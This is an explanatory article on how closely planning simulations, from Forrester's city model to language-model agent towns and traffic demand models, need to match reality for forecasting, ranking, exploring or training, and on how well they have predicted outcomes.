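# AI-driven simulation for city planning, economic policy and geopolitical scenarios: the fidelity it needs and its record of prediction

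## What a planning simulation is and what AI agents change

A planning simulation is a model or an organised game in which people try out a decision before they make it. A transport department might use one to see where traffic would go if it closed a bridge. A finance ministry might use one to see which households would lose from a new tax, and a defence staff might use one to explore how a rival government could respond to a blockade. Planners have worked this way for decades, mostly with equations and rules that a modeller wrote by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also used *AI agents* in simulations. These are simulated people, firms or governments whose choices come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what should come next.

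An AI agent can argue with a neighbour about a bus route in fluent English, but many researchers have not checked whether real residents would argue that way or ride the bus.

### The terms

Strictly, a *simulation* is a model that runs step by step to show how a system might develop under stated conditions. One example is a program that moves every commuter in a city through a weekday with a bridge closed. An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which the interactions of many individual decision-makers produce the overall result. In the classic example, the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, simulated households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and the town divides into separate districts. "Agent" in this older sense does not mean an AI, since Schelling's households follow a simple rule. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central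 challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that such a model shows one mechanism that would be enough to produce a pattern, but the real pattern may have other causes. For segregation, an obvious candidate is redlining, the refusal of mortgages to whole districts.

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known data. An economist might alter the share of income that simulated households save until the model reproduces last year's national savings. A good match proves little, because a model with enough adjustable parameters will match almost anything. *Validation* is a harder test because it compares the output with data that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate the model. A city can calibrate its traffic model to counts from half its roads and then compare the output with counts from the other half. *Face validity* is only the judgement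 that the behaviour looks reasonable, as when retired diplomats read the record of a simulated crisis and find the ministers' replies believable.

In a *hindcast*, the model starts from a past date and the modeller compares its output with what followed. For example, a modeller might load a model of the economy with data up to the end of 2006 and see whether it produces the recession of 2008. A *prospective forecast* is one recorded before anyone knows the outcome, such as the passenger numbers a transport agency publishes before a tram line opens. The difference is large for AI agents because the outcome may already be in the language model's training text, a problem called *data leakage*. When AI agents play the governments of Europe in July 1914, for example, their language model has been trained on many accounts of how that crisis ended. Larooij and Törnberg raise the same problem for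 social science, where a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may only repeat findings in the training text.

A *baseline* is a simple forecast that a simulation must beat to show that it adds anything. For inflation, the baseline can often be last quarter's rate. A simulation's *predictive value* is how much more accurately it predicts outcomes not used to build it than the baseline does. A very detailed simulation can have no predictive value.

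### Four uses

People use simulations for four purposes. The first is to forecast an outcome, such as the number of passengers on a new tram line in its third year. The second is to rank options, for example by comparing how much the tram line and a road toll would relieve the city centre. The third is to explore what could happen and find a chain of events that nobody had considered, such as a port strike during a blockade. The fourth is to train people, as when officials rehearse a flood evacuation.

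A good record in one of these uses is weak evidence about the others, because each tolerates different mistakes. A traffic model that overstates every journey time by a fifth forecasts badly, but it may still rank the tram and the toll correctly because the error affects both. The reverse failure is harder to spot. A model tuned to reproduce today's traffic exactly can still be wrong about how drivers respond to prices, and it will forecast well until somebody introduces a toll. Exploration needs plausible variety more than accuracy. A crisis simulation that turns up one overlooked route to war is useful even if the route is unlikely, but if the route appears in 30 runs out of 100, that does not make its probability 30 per cent. Training succeeds if the trainees do better afterwards, which a scenario with invented facts can achieve.

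So the *fidelity* a simulation needs (how closely it matches the real system in detail, behaviour, causal structure and input data) depends on what it is for. Larooij and Törnberg likewise require output to have "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". In their example, a simulation models how a platform's algorithm affects its users. They say that showing the simulated posts read like human posts does little to support such a simulation, and that the modeller should look at behaviour such as sharing.

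The uses are easy to confuse, partly because software has merged them. A 1994 article in The American Prospect traced computer policy games to two lines of work. In the 1960s, the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University wrote role-playing games for teaching and social theory. Separately, modellers used equations to project how complex systems behave. Later computer games combined the two approaches.

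The city model in Jay Forrester's 1969 book *Urban Dynamics* did well in one use and poorly in another. Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), represented a city as nine quantities, three each for businesses, housing and workers, with flows between them that speed up or slow down as the quantities change. He used the model to judge policies, and in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) he reported that four common remedies for poor city centres (jobs for the unemployed, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing) ranged from neutral to highly detrimental. In the model, cheap housing draws in poor people until they outnumber the jobs, and it occupies land that employers could have used. Forrester concluded that cities should demolish slum housing and build less low-cost housing.

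The evidence behind this ranking was thin. According to the history *A Systemic Shift*, Forrester gave no sources for his assumptions, including the 50-year life of slum housing that implied demolishing 2 per cent of it each year. In October 1972 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development gave his group about $210,000 to test the model in Lowell, Massachusetts. Officials there distrusted the data, and some objected that the model left out the suburbs. The department never extended the contract. Other researchers in Forrester's field hardly tested the model either. Bartelet, in *Slum dynamics*, found only two papers that evaluated it in 35 years of the field's own journal. According to the history site Bunk, the game designer Will Wright came across Forrester's book while trying to understand how real cities worked. He drew on it for SimCity, but the game's success doesn't show that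 the model was right about slum clearance.

### How a language model becomes a simulated person

The best-known example is now history. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a small town called Smallville, in the style of the video game The Sims, and put 25 residents in it. An early version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, generated their behaviour. (Verbs such as "goes" or "invites" are shorthand when the subject is an AI agent, as Park and colleagues point out.)

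Each resident begins as a persona, a paragraph of plain English. John Lin's paragraph covers his pharmacy, his wife and son, and his opinion of the neighbours. The program splits it into separate statements and stores them as his first memories. After that it adds a dated sentence to his file for each thing that happens within his sight, however dull: someone is studying over coffee, the refrigerator is empty. The file soon outgrows what the language model can take in at once, so the program scores the entries and passes on only the highest:

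score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, it multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, so recency falls to about 89 per cent of its original value after a day without retrieval. The language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10; it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

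Two further steps, reflection and planning, keep the behaviour coherent. Two or three times a game day, the program has the language model draw general conclusions from the latest hundred entries, and it files those "reflections" as well. When a student called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked the dormitory neighbour he passed most often if he had no reflections, but Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he had them. Planning is needed because, when the researchers asked the model only what Klaus would do at a given moment, it sent him to lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one. The program therefore has the model sketch the whole day first, then fill in the hours, then blocks of 5 to 15 minutes.

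At each step of the simulation, the program writes a prompt describing who the resident is, the time, what he is doing, what he has just seen, and his relevant memories. The language model generates a sentence describing whether he continues or reacts, and how. Ordinary code then carries out the action. It moves the figure to the right room, changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee", and adds the event to the file of every resident close enough to notice. Those entries go into later prompts.

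Park and colleagues gave one resident, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the event. After two game days, 13 of the 25 residents knew about the party, and 5 of the 12 who had been invited attended. When the researchers interviewed the seven absentees, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. This outcome has face validity because people who have organised parties will recognise it.

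The formal evaluation measured face validity too. A hundred paid evaluators ranked interview answers by believability, comparing the residents' answers with those from cut-down versions of the software and from crowdworkers who had watched a replay and written in character. On a scale similar to chess ratings, the full system scored 29.9, the crowdworkers 23.0, and the version without memory, reflection or planning 21.2. The added parts therefore make the characters more convincing, but the evaluation cannot show whether they behave like people in a real town, because there is no real John Lin to compare with the simulated one. Some lapses were obvious, such as residents walking into shops after closing time and Isabella rarely refusing anyone's suggestion for the party, even when it didn't suit her.

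Later work has kept the basic design and changed the scale. Simulating the 25 residents for two game days cost thousands of dollars. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated societies of a million agents, and city simulators such as AgentSociety place AI agents in an urban setting. *Infected Smallville* (2025) used the original town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, to study how the threat of disease changes the agents' movements and conversations.

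AI agents can respond to a wider range of situations than older agent-based models. Modellers do not have to write a rule for a burning breakfast, because the language model will produce a response to any situation the program can describe. But AI agents are harder to test. A modeller can read an if-then rule and change it, whereas nobody can say with confidence why a language model gave a particular reply, and the same prompt may produce a different one next time. Of the 35 studies with interacting AI agents that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements of realism, and 22 used such judgements as their main test. In some of these studies, another language model did the judging.

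In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (2025), Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues see practical value for AI agents in interactive simulations and serious games, mostly to train people, but have doubts about using them for explanation and prediction. They also warn that when planners use AI agents for exploration, the simulated people may avoid the aggression and conflict that planners most need to see, because AI companies train their models to be helpful and harmless.

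### Where the ambition came from

In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had specialists play governments in imagined Cold War crises, and American planners began using computers to predict traffic and land use. Forrester made the best-known argument for going further. He told a congressional subcommittee in 1970 that nobody sends a spacecraft to the moon without simulating its path, and asked why governments adopt laws without testing them. He answered the objection that we know too little to model a society by saying that "All laws are passed on the basis of models", meaning the vague ones in legislators' heads, and that a computer model at least makes its assumptions explicit. Three years later the planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which criticized the city models of the 1960s. Lee listed seven faults,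 among them that the models tried to do too much at once, needed too much data, gave results too coarse for the policies in question and cost too much. San Francisco had abandoned one after spending $500,000 on it. Batty (2001), who had built such models, accepted the complaints about data and money in *Models in planning* but thought the biggest problem was that the models did not address what policymakers wanted to know.

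Proponents of AI agents think they can now put believable people into the model. Park and colleagues wrote of "powerful simulations of human behavior to test and prototype social systems and theories", and of rehearsing difficult conversations safely before having them. *City models*, by Ritter, Herzog and colleagues, objects that existing models of cities mostly neglect the mindsets of citizens, and its 2025 preprint describes the "exciting possibilities" that language models offer here. Companies already sell simulated people as a service. The promise for planners is roughly that a council could test its housing plan on a simulated town whose residents have jobs, debts and grudges, watch them respond to the plan and to one another, and correct the plan before real residents have to live with it.

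## Matching the level of detail to the decision

How much detail a simulated town needs depends on the decision the council will use it to make. The council may need to model every household or only district totals, and journeys by the minute or by the day. Before anyone builds the model, the council should therefore write down the decision, the quantity it depends on, and the largest acceptable error in that quantity.

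A council considering a road toll for its city centre might work out that the toll is worth its cost if peak traffic falls by at least 5 per cent. If a rough calculation from other cities suggests a fall of 12 per cent, the estimate could be 7 points too high and the toll would still be worthwhile, so a fairly crude model will do. If the toll needed an 11 per cent cut, the estimate could be only 1 point too high. Models of driver behaviour are rarely that accurate, and the council would probably learn more from a six-month trial.

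The tolerable error then guides the choice on each dimension of fidelity. *Resolution* is how finely the model divides space, time and people. A model of a toll aimed at the morning peak needs traffic by the hour, but probably not by the minute. *Behavioural detail* is the range of responses that simulated people can make. Drivers facing a toll must be able to change their route or departure time, take the bus or stay at home, but the model can leave out their opinions of their neighbours. *Causal structure* is which things affect which others in the model. If emptier roads attract new drivers into the centre, a model without that link will overstate how much the toll cuts traffic. *Input quality* is the accuracy and age of the data, such as the travel survey that records who drives where.

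High fidelity on one dimension does not make up for low fidelity on another. Smallville, the simulated town of AI agents, modelled behaviour in detail but used no data from any real town. A modeller should work on the largest source of error in the quantity that matters. Suppose an old survey contributes an error of 4 points and coarse time steps contribute half a point. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(16 + 0.25), or 4.03 points. Eliminating the time-step error would only reduce the total to 4.00.

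### Why added detail can reduce accuracy

Each part a modeller adds brings more parameters to estimate, usually from the same data. Suppose half of 2,000 survey respondents say they would stop driving if they had to pay. The sampling error is about 1 percentage point. Splitting the sample into 20 districts and five income groups leaves 20 people in each of the 100 cells and raises the error in each to about 11 points. The split is worth making if the groups differ by 30 points, but if they differ by 3, the detailed model mostly reproduces noise.

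Parameters also interact. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied models for which no checking data exist, such as projections of a new epidemic. They gave each parameter a range of plausible values, ran the model on many combinations and measured how widely the outputs spread. Then they traced the spread (strictly, the variance) to its sources. With three uncertain parameters the shares add up to one:

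S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1

S₁ is the share of the spread due to the first parameter alone, and S₁₂ is the share due to the first and second acting together, as when the response to a toll depends on how good the buses are. Three parameters give 7 such terms, and ten give 1,023. Puy and colleagues summarise a model by its *effective dimensions*. One is the number of parameters that each account for more than 5 per cent of the spread, alone or through interactions. The other is the highest order of interaction needed to explain 99 per cent of the spread.

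To check that their result did not depend on one type of equation, they generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 kinds of curve. The spread tended to grow when parameters and interactions increased together. Adding parameters without higher-order interactions did not necessarily widen it, but adding interactions among a fixed 15 parameters did.

They found the same in real models. One tracks radioactive material from a waste store through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock to people who drink contaminated water. As the researchers added these stages, the number of influential parameters rose from 1 to 2, then 5, then 6, and uncertainty rose most at the step from buffer to rock. They therefore concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which the model can estimate fairly well, instead of the dose that reaches people,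 as US rules usually do.

But a narrower range of results doesn't make a model more accurate. Puy and colleagues also examined a formula for irrigation water. Modellers can calculate one of its steps with any of about 50 equations, and two of the most popular can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more. A modeller who picks one of them gets a narrower range of results without learning anything about water. In the same way, a simple model can look precise because it implicitly fixes everything it leaves out. The study is good evidence that adding detail tends to widen a model's range of results when its uncertainties are fully counted. It can't show that the simpler model is closer to the truth, and Puy and colleagues describe their position as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful".

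Detail also makes a model harder to test. *Mind the hubris* (2022) explains why with geometry. Every combination of parameter values can be treated as a point in a box with one dimension per parameter. The corners are combinations in which several parameters are far from their middle values at once. With two parameters, 21 per cent of the box lies outside the largest circle that fits in it. With ten, more than 99 per cent lies outside the largest ball. A modeller who varies one parameter at a time never leaves the ball, and covering the rest takes thousands of runs, which is impractical when each run takes days. Puy and colleagues suspect that people may trust detailed models partly because nobody has the resources to prove them wrong. Simulations with AI agents have the same problem, because every run costs money and the wording of each persona and prompt is another thing to vary.

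Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 32 papers with 97 comparisons of the accuracy of simple and complex forecasting methods. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had errors 27 per cent larger on average. In one of these papers, ten elaborate statistical models of air passenger numbers were less accurate than *exponential smoothing*, a running average that gives most weight to recent data, which had about 11 per cent less error.

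Green and Armstrong's findings are not a case against detailed simulation in general. By "simple" they mean that the people using the forecast can understand how it was made, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. Most of their comparisons (62 of 97) concern methods that extend a past series into the future, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a new policy. They also call their own estimates crude. Later results are more favourable to complexity. In the M5 forecasting competition of 2020, which used Walmart's sales data, machine-learning entries clearly beat the simple benchmarks. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), had already warned that simple models do not necessarily predict new data better. Combining many models often reduces error, though it adds complexity. Green and Armstrong's findings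 still give planners a reason to test a complex model against a simple baseline before relying on it. In one simulated city, for example, a simpler rule for choosing destinations beat a more elaborate one.

Ecologists have a method for managing this trade-off. In 2005 Volker Grimm and colleagues argued that a model should be neither too simple nor too complex, and proposed *pattern-oriented modelling* to find the middle. The modeller collects several patterns from the real system at different scales and keeps only the structure needed to reproduce them all. For a city these might be traffic by hour, the spread of journey lengths and car ownership by district. A model that is too simple will miss at least one pattern, and any part that helps reproduce none of them can be removed. *From known to unknown unknowns through pattern-oriented modelling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Grimm,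 2024) describes a further test, which is to check whether the output contains real patterns that nobody used in building the model. A model of beech forest implied that neighbouring trees in the canopy differ in age by 60 years on average, and surveys made decades earlier confirmed this. The method has a good rationale and examples like this one to support it, but the hump-shaped curve its proponents draw, with usefulness highest at medium complexity, illustrates their argument and is not based on measurements.

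### When detail is worth its cost

Some decisions depend on details that a coarse model averages away, such as how unevenly a policy's effects fall. If a fuel tax costs a quarter of households £40 a month and the rest nothing, the average is £10. A model with one average household would get the total right but would not predict protests by the households that pay. A finance ministry that cares who loses needs simulated households that differ in income, car use and location, and data good enough to represent each type.

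Bottlenecks are a second case, because queues can form even when average demand is below capacity. Suppose a bridge can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, and traffic is 5,000 in the peak hour and 3,000 in each of the two hours around it. A model that uses the three-hour average of about 3,700 would show no queue, but 1,000 vehicles are waiting at the end of the peak hour. The same problem arises with hospital beds, port cranes and ammunition. Detail is worth having where capacity runs short, and a modeller can often keep the rest of the system coarse.

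Green and Armstrong's own review includes a study of traffic accidents in which separate models for urban and other roads were more accurate than a single model in 76 to 85 per cent of 63 comparisons, depending on the measure. They expect splitting a problem to help when the parts respond to different causes and the forecaster has good data on each.

Causal structure matters most when a policy has no precedent. In a city that has never had a toll, no amount of past traffic data can show how drivers would respond to one. The modeller has to represent how drivers choose, including what a journey is worth to them, which of them have alternatives, and what those alternatives cost. That can require a more complicated model, but finer resolution alone will not help. Wang and colleagues point out that very detailed models often rely on imposed data where modellers do not understand the mechanism.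 Such models may reproduce only behaviour that has already been observed, and so miss the unusual case the planner is asking about.

### Ranking two options with a poor model

Suppose the council now has to choose between the toll and a tram line. The toll would cut traffic by 12 per cent and the tram by 9 per cent, but the council does not know this. It has a model whose estimate for each option has an error of 5 points, meaning that about two estimates in three fall within 5 points of the truth. These forecasts are weak. If the council used them to judge whether the toll would cut traffic by at least 10 per cent, it would be right only about 66 per cent of the time.

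For the choice between the options, though, what matters is the error in the difference between the two estimates:

error of the difference = √(2 × 25 × (1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between the two errors. It is 1 if the model always misses by the same amount for both options, and 0 if a miss on one says nothing about a miss on the other. With r = 0.9 the error of the difference is 2.2 points, well under the true gap of 3, and the model picks the toll about 91 per cent of the time. With r = 0 the error is 7.1 points and the model picks the toll about 66 per cent of the time, when a coin would manage 50. To reach 91 per cent with independent errors, the council would need a model with an error of about 1.6 points on each option, three times better than the one it has. (These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth.)

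A model that cannot accurately forecast the size of an outcome may still rank two options correctly if its errors are nearly the same for both. This often happens when the errors come from shared inputs. For example, if the council's population forecast is too high, a model comparing a toll with a tram will overstate traffic under both. Modellers can make the errors more alike by running both options on the same synthetic population with the same random draws.

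The method fails when an error affects only one option. A toll works through prices and a tram through travel times, so a model can get one response right and the other wrong. Suppose the model ignores drivers who would shift their journeys to avoid the peak charge, and so understates the toll's effect by 4 points, predicting 8 per cent for the toll and 9 for the tram. Even with r = 0.9, the council would pick the better option only about 33 per cent of the time. A higher correlation would lower that figure, because the model would favour the wrong option more consistently. Testing the model on many combinations of input values gives an estimate of r, but it will not reveal a response that the modeller left out. Even a correct ranking does not show whether the better option is worth its cost, which depends on the absolute size of its effect.

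Epidemic modelling offers some evidence on how often rankings hold up. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023) compared projections from separate modelling groups for the same set of interventions. The projected number of infections under full reopening varied widely, but full reopening came out worst in every model. This consistency was unexpected, given how little was known about the interventions at the time. The models disagreed on the order for one objective, the probability of a second outbreak. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with actual events, since all the groups may have shared a mistaken assumption.

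*Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (2019) ranked three classes of intervention for the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, using a large set of published models. The ranking depended on how the disease spread, how well each intervention worked and how much money was available. An intervention that prevented many cases could still be the wrong choice if it cost too much. The researchers estimated that resolving the right uncertainty could cut expected cases by more than half, so field data might have been a better investment in that outbreak than a finer model.

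### What each use calls for

The same reasoning gives a starting point for each of the four uses of a simulation.

| Use | Resolution | Behaviour | Causal structure | Input data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast an outcome | As coarse as the quantity forecast, finer at bottlenecks | Average responses, calibrated | Can be thin if conditions will stay much the same | Accurate and recent |
| Rank options | Fine enough to separate the options and show who loses | Right for the responses on which the options differ | Essential wherever the options work differently | Moderate, if errors affect all options alike |
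| Explore possibilities | Usually coarse, so that many runs are affordable | Varied, including hostile and foolish choices | Several rival versions | Wide ranges |
| Train people | Whatever trainees will see and handle | Believable reactions to the trainees' moves | Good decisions must lead to better results | Can be invented |

Puy and colleagues see the best case for complexity in exploration, because a richer model can show the full range of behaviour that its assumptions allow and may produce unexpected results. That benefit depends on running the model across its range, so a single highly detailed run is of little use for exploring.

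### Limits that no detail removes

Even a model with the right structure and good data will miss some outcomes, because chance plays a part in them. Hofman and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary extremes. In "skill world", the success of a book or a song depends almost entirely on its quality, so a forecaster who could measure quality would predict success nearly perfectly. In "luck world", quality hardly matters, and even a perfect forecaster could do no better than predict average success for everything. Real systems lie somewhere between. A study of 50,000 mobile phone users found them at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time in any given hour, so a guess that someone is in their usual place would be right that often. Events such as the 2008 financial crisis are at the other end, and some writers think nobody could have predicted them in any meaningful way.

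*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of predicting individual lives, in which even the best entries did poorly. Researchers used a US study that had followed children from birth, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, from data gathered up to age nine. They also saw the outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than a true forecast. The organisers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes had been held back, using a scale on which 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship and about 0.05 for the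 other four outcomes, only somewhat better than a model with four variables chosen by an expert.

Better algorithms than those of 2017 might not do much to change this. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) divide prediction error into *irreducible error*, the variation among people who look identical in the data, and *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such people. A better algorithm can shrink only the learning error. More variables reduce the irreducible error but can raise the learning error, because the model must estimate more relationships from the same families. With 1,000 variables, the single effects and pairwise interactions already make 500,500 parameters.

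The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to see where the irreducible error came from. One girl's father died after the last survey the teams could use, her mother became depressed, and her grades collapsed. A boy did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. No synthetic population will contain such facts in advance, however many attributes it gives each person.

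The difficulty of predicting individual outcomes matters less to planners than it might seem, because they mostly need totals. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals vary a great deal. If each of 10,000 households has an independent 5 per cent chance of eviction, the total will be close to 500, with a standard deviation of about 22, even though nobody can predict which households will be evicted. This estimate depends on the outcomes being independent. A recession raises every household's risk at once, and rumours and fashions spread because people copy one another. In those cases unexpected individual outcomes add up instead of cancelling out.

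When people copy one another, small accidents at the start can also decide the outcome. A song that a few early listeners happen to choose attracts more listeners because it is already popular, and may become a hit as a result. Weather forecasters face a stricter version of this problem. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from figures rounded to three decimal places, and the new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. If a small error doubles every three days, it is about a thousand times larger after 30 days, and halving the initial error by collecting better data extends the useful forecast by only three days. A modeller can run the simulation many times from slightly different starting points and report the range of results, which will often be wide.

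Single events, such as whether a government orders a blockade, are the hardest to predict because there is no group over which to average. Simulating the crisis a thousand times would show how the outcome varies under the modeller's assumptions, but more runs would not correct those assumptions if they are wrong about the people giving the order.

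## Building a conventional model of a city

Most planners still simulate city traffic without AI agents, using equations fitted to surveys and traffic counts. A modeller hired by the council that is weighing a toll against a tram line may well start with the traditional design, the *four-step model*. It takes the homes and jobs in each part of the city as given and calculates the traffic from them.

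### From households to traffic

The modeller divides the region into zones and lists the households and jobs in each. *Trip generation* then estimates how many trips begin and end in each zone, using rates from household surveys. *Making a Model a Good Predictive Tool* (Rossi, 2016) reports about 7.8 trips a day per household for Baltimore.

*Trip distribution* assigns trips to destinations. Each destination attracts trips in proportion to its size, discounted for the time it takes to get there. Suppose a suburb sends out 1,000 commuters, who can work in the centre (20,000 jobs, 30 minutes away) or at a business park (5,000 jobs, 10 minutes away). If the discount is e^(−0.05 × minutes), where e is about 2.718, the centre has a weight of 20,000 × 0.223, or about 4,460, and the park has a weight of 5,000 × 0.607, or about 3,030. The model assigns 595 commuters to the centre and 405 to the park.

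*Mode choice* splits the trips between car, transit and other means. *Route assignment* puts the car trips on the road network. The program sends drivers along the quickest routes, recalculates travel times as roads fill, and reroutes drivers until hardly anyone could save time by switching. The modeller can then feed the new travel times back into the earlier steps, since congestion also affects where people go and how they travel.

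The last step usually treats a whole peak period as a single block, so it can assign more cars to a road than the road can carry. In Rossi's runs of the newer Baltimore model, about 14 per cent of peak mileage was on roads above their capacity. On a real road the surplus cars would queue, as at the bridge in the earlier example. According to *Key Enhancements to the WFRCMAG Four Step Travel Demand Model*, from the US transport research centre NITC, the method's other steps respond only weakly to housing density, the mix of land uses and the layout of streets, all of which affect how people travel.

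### One coefficient and a $9 toll

For mode choice, modellers usually use the *logit* formula:

P(car) = e^V(car) / (e^V(car) + e^V(transit))

P(car) is the share of travellers who drive. V is a score for each option, which the modeller calculates from its travel time, its price and a constant for everything else. The coefficients on time and price come from surveys of what people chose and the travel times and prices of the alternatives.

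Suppose 30 per cent of people travelling into the centre drive and 70 per cent take transit, and the council introduces a $9 toll, the peak charge when New York's scheme began in 2025. If the price coefficient is −0.03 per dollar, the toll lowers the score for driving by 0.27. This multiplies the odds of driving, which were 30 to 70 or 0.429, by e^(−0.27), or 0.763. The new odds are 0.327, so the car share falls to 0.327 / 1.327, or 24.7 per cent. If the coefficient is −0.02, the car share falls to 26.4 per cent.

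The two results look close, but car trips fall by 18 per cent in one case and 12 per cent in the other. If the toll is worth its cost only when it removes at least 15 per cent of car trips, the decision depends on which coefficient is right. Finer zones or a more exact map of bus stops would not narrow the gap. The revenue forecast depends much less on the coefficient, because most drivers pay the toll in both cases. With a million trips a day, the toll would raise $2.22 million or $2.37 million a day, a difference of 7 per cent.

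A modeller could easily be unsure which value is right. If a survey gives an estimate of −0.025 with a standard error of 0.005, both values are within one standard error of it. Both also imply believable behaviour. If the time coefficient is −0.01 per minute, travellers would pay $20 or $30 to save an hour, depending on the value chosen. In a city that has never had a toll, the survey will cover only fares, fuel and parking charges, so the modeller also has to assume that people would respond to a toll in the same way.

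The formula also overstates the combined share of similar options. If the council painted half its buses blue and the modeller entered them as a new option with the same score as the old one, the predicted car share would drop from 30 per cent to 18, though nothing had changed for travellers. Modellers avoid this by grouping similar options. In the two-option version here, everyone who gives up driving takes transit, so a model for a real toll would need more options.

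### Simulating individual travellers

A four-step model handles trips in bulk and ignores the links between them. A mother who drops her son at school on the way to work may be unable to switch to the tram, however high the road toll, but the model treats the school run and the commute as separate trips. An *activity-based model* instead simulates each person's day. It needs a *synthetic population*, a list of invented households whose combined statistics match those of the real population.

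Modellers often build the list by *iterative proportional fitting*. Suppose the census shows that a district has 1,000 households, of which 600 are small and 400 large, and that 300 of the 1,000 have no car. It does not publish how many small households have no car. A survey of 100 households does cover both facts:

| | No car | Car | Survey total | Census total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small household | 30 | 30 | 60 | 600 |
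| Large household | 5 | 35 | 40 | 400 |

The program scales each row to match its census total, which here means multiplying everything by ten. This gives 350 households without a car instead of 300, so the program scales the columns to match their totals too. The rows then no longer add up exactly, so it repeats both steps until the rows and columns fit. The result is 260 small households without a car, 340 small ones with a car, 40 large ones without a car and 360 large ones with a car. The program then copies survey households into each cell until it reaches these numbers.

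The fitting forces the list to match the census totals, so the match is no evidence that the rest of the list is right. The method also keeps the survey's link between household size and car ownership, including any errors in it. In the example, the 40 large households without a car are copies of five real ones. If those five live near a station, the model will underestimate how badly a cut in bus services would affect such households.

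The model then simulates a chain of choices for each synthetic person, mostly with a logit formula. Long-term choices come first, such as where to work, how many cars the household owns and whether to buy a transit pass. Next come the day's activities and the *tours*, round trips from home that may include several stops. The Atlanta Regional Commission's model selects a tour's destination, then the half-hours in which it leaves home and returns, and then the mode of travel. If the formula gives a person a 24.7 per cent chance of driving, the program draws a random number to decide whether that person drives. The output is a complete diary for everyone in the region, so planners may be tempted to read it in finer detail than the data justify. The US National Academies' *Activity-Based Travel Demand Models* (2014) cautions that such estimates are precise, but that users should consider carefully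 how accurate they are at fine levels of detail.

Ferdous, Bhat and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of the Four-Step Versus Tour-Based Models*, tested whether the extra detail makes a model more accurate. Columbus, Ohio, had a model of each type, built from the same data. They ran both for 1990, 2000 and 2005, before and after several road projects and large developments, and compared the results with census figures and traffic counts. The tour-based model did slightly better across the region, for example on when people left for work, but in 2005 its average error on car ownership was 19 per cent, against 15 per cent for the four-step model. Neither model was clearly more accurate on the volume of traffic on particular roads near the projects. One reason may be that the detailed diaries went into the same coarse route assignment, which grouped the day into four periods. The projects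 were also new roads and buildings, whereas the links between a person's trips should matter most for policies such as tolls, and Columbus had no toll to test.

Network simulators address the weakness in route assignment. MATSim, an open-source program, gives each synthetic person a plan for the day and runs all the plans together on a road network, where each road is a queue that holds a limited number of vehicles and releases them at a limited rate. It then scores each plan, adding points for time spent at work or at home and subtracting them for travel, lateness and tolls. Before the next run, the program gives some people a new route, departure time or mode, while the others mostly repeat the best plan they have tried. After perhaps hundreds of runs the scores stop improving, and the modeller reads off the traffic. The result represents a day when everyone has adapted to the toll, so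 it is a poor guide to the first week after a toll is introduced. The toll also enters the score through a price coefficient, so the uncertainty in the logit example remains.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. A Berkeley Lab simulator runs about 19 million trips on the San Francisco Bay Area's network of about a million road links in around five minutes.

### Matching today's traffic

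A new model rarely reproduces the city's traffic at first, so the modeller calibrates it by adjusting trip rates, constants or the table of trips between zones to fit traffic counts and travel times from a *base year*, usually a recent one.

Many different trip tables can fit the same data but lead to different forecasts. Suppose a counter on a road into the centre records 1,000 cars an hour. They might be 800 cars passing through and 200 with business in the centre, or the reverse. If a toll would divert half of the through traffic to a ring road but deter only a tenth of the rest, it would remove 420 cars an hour from the road under the first table and 180 under the second.

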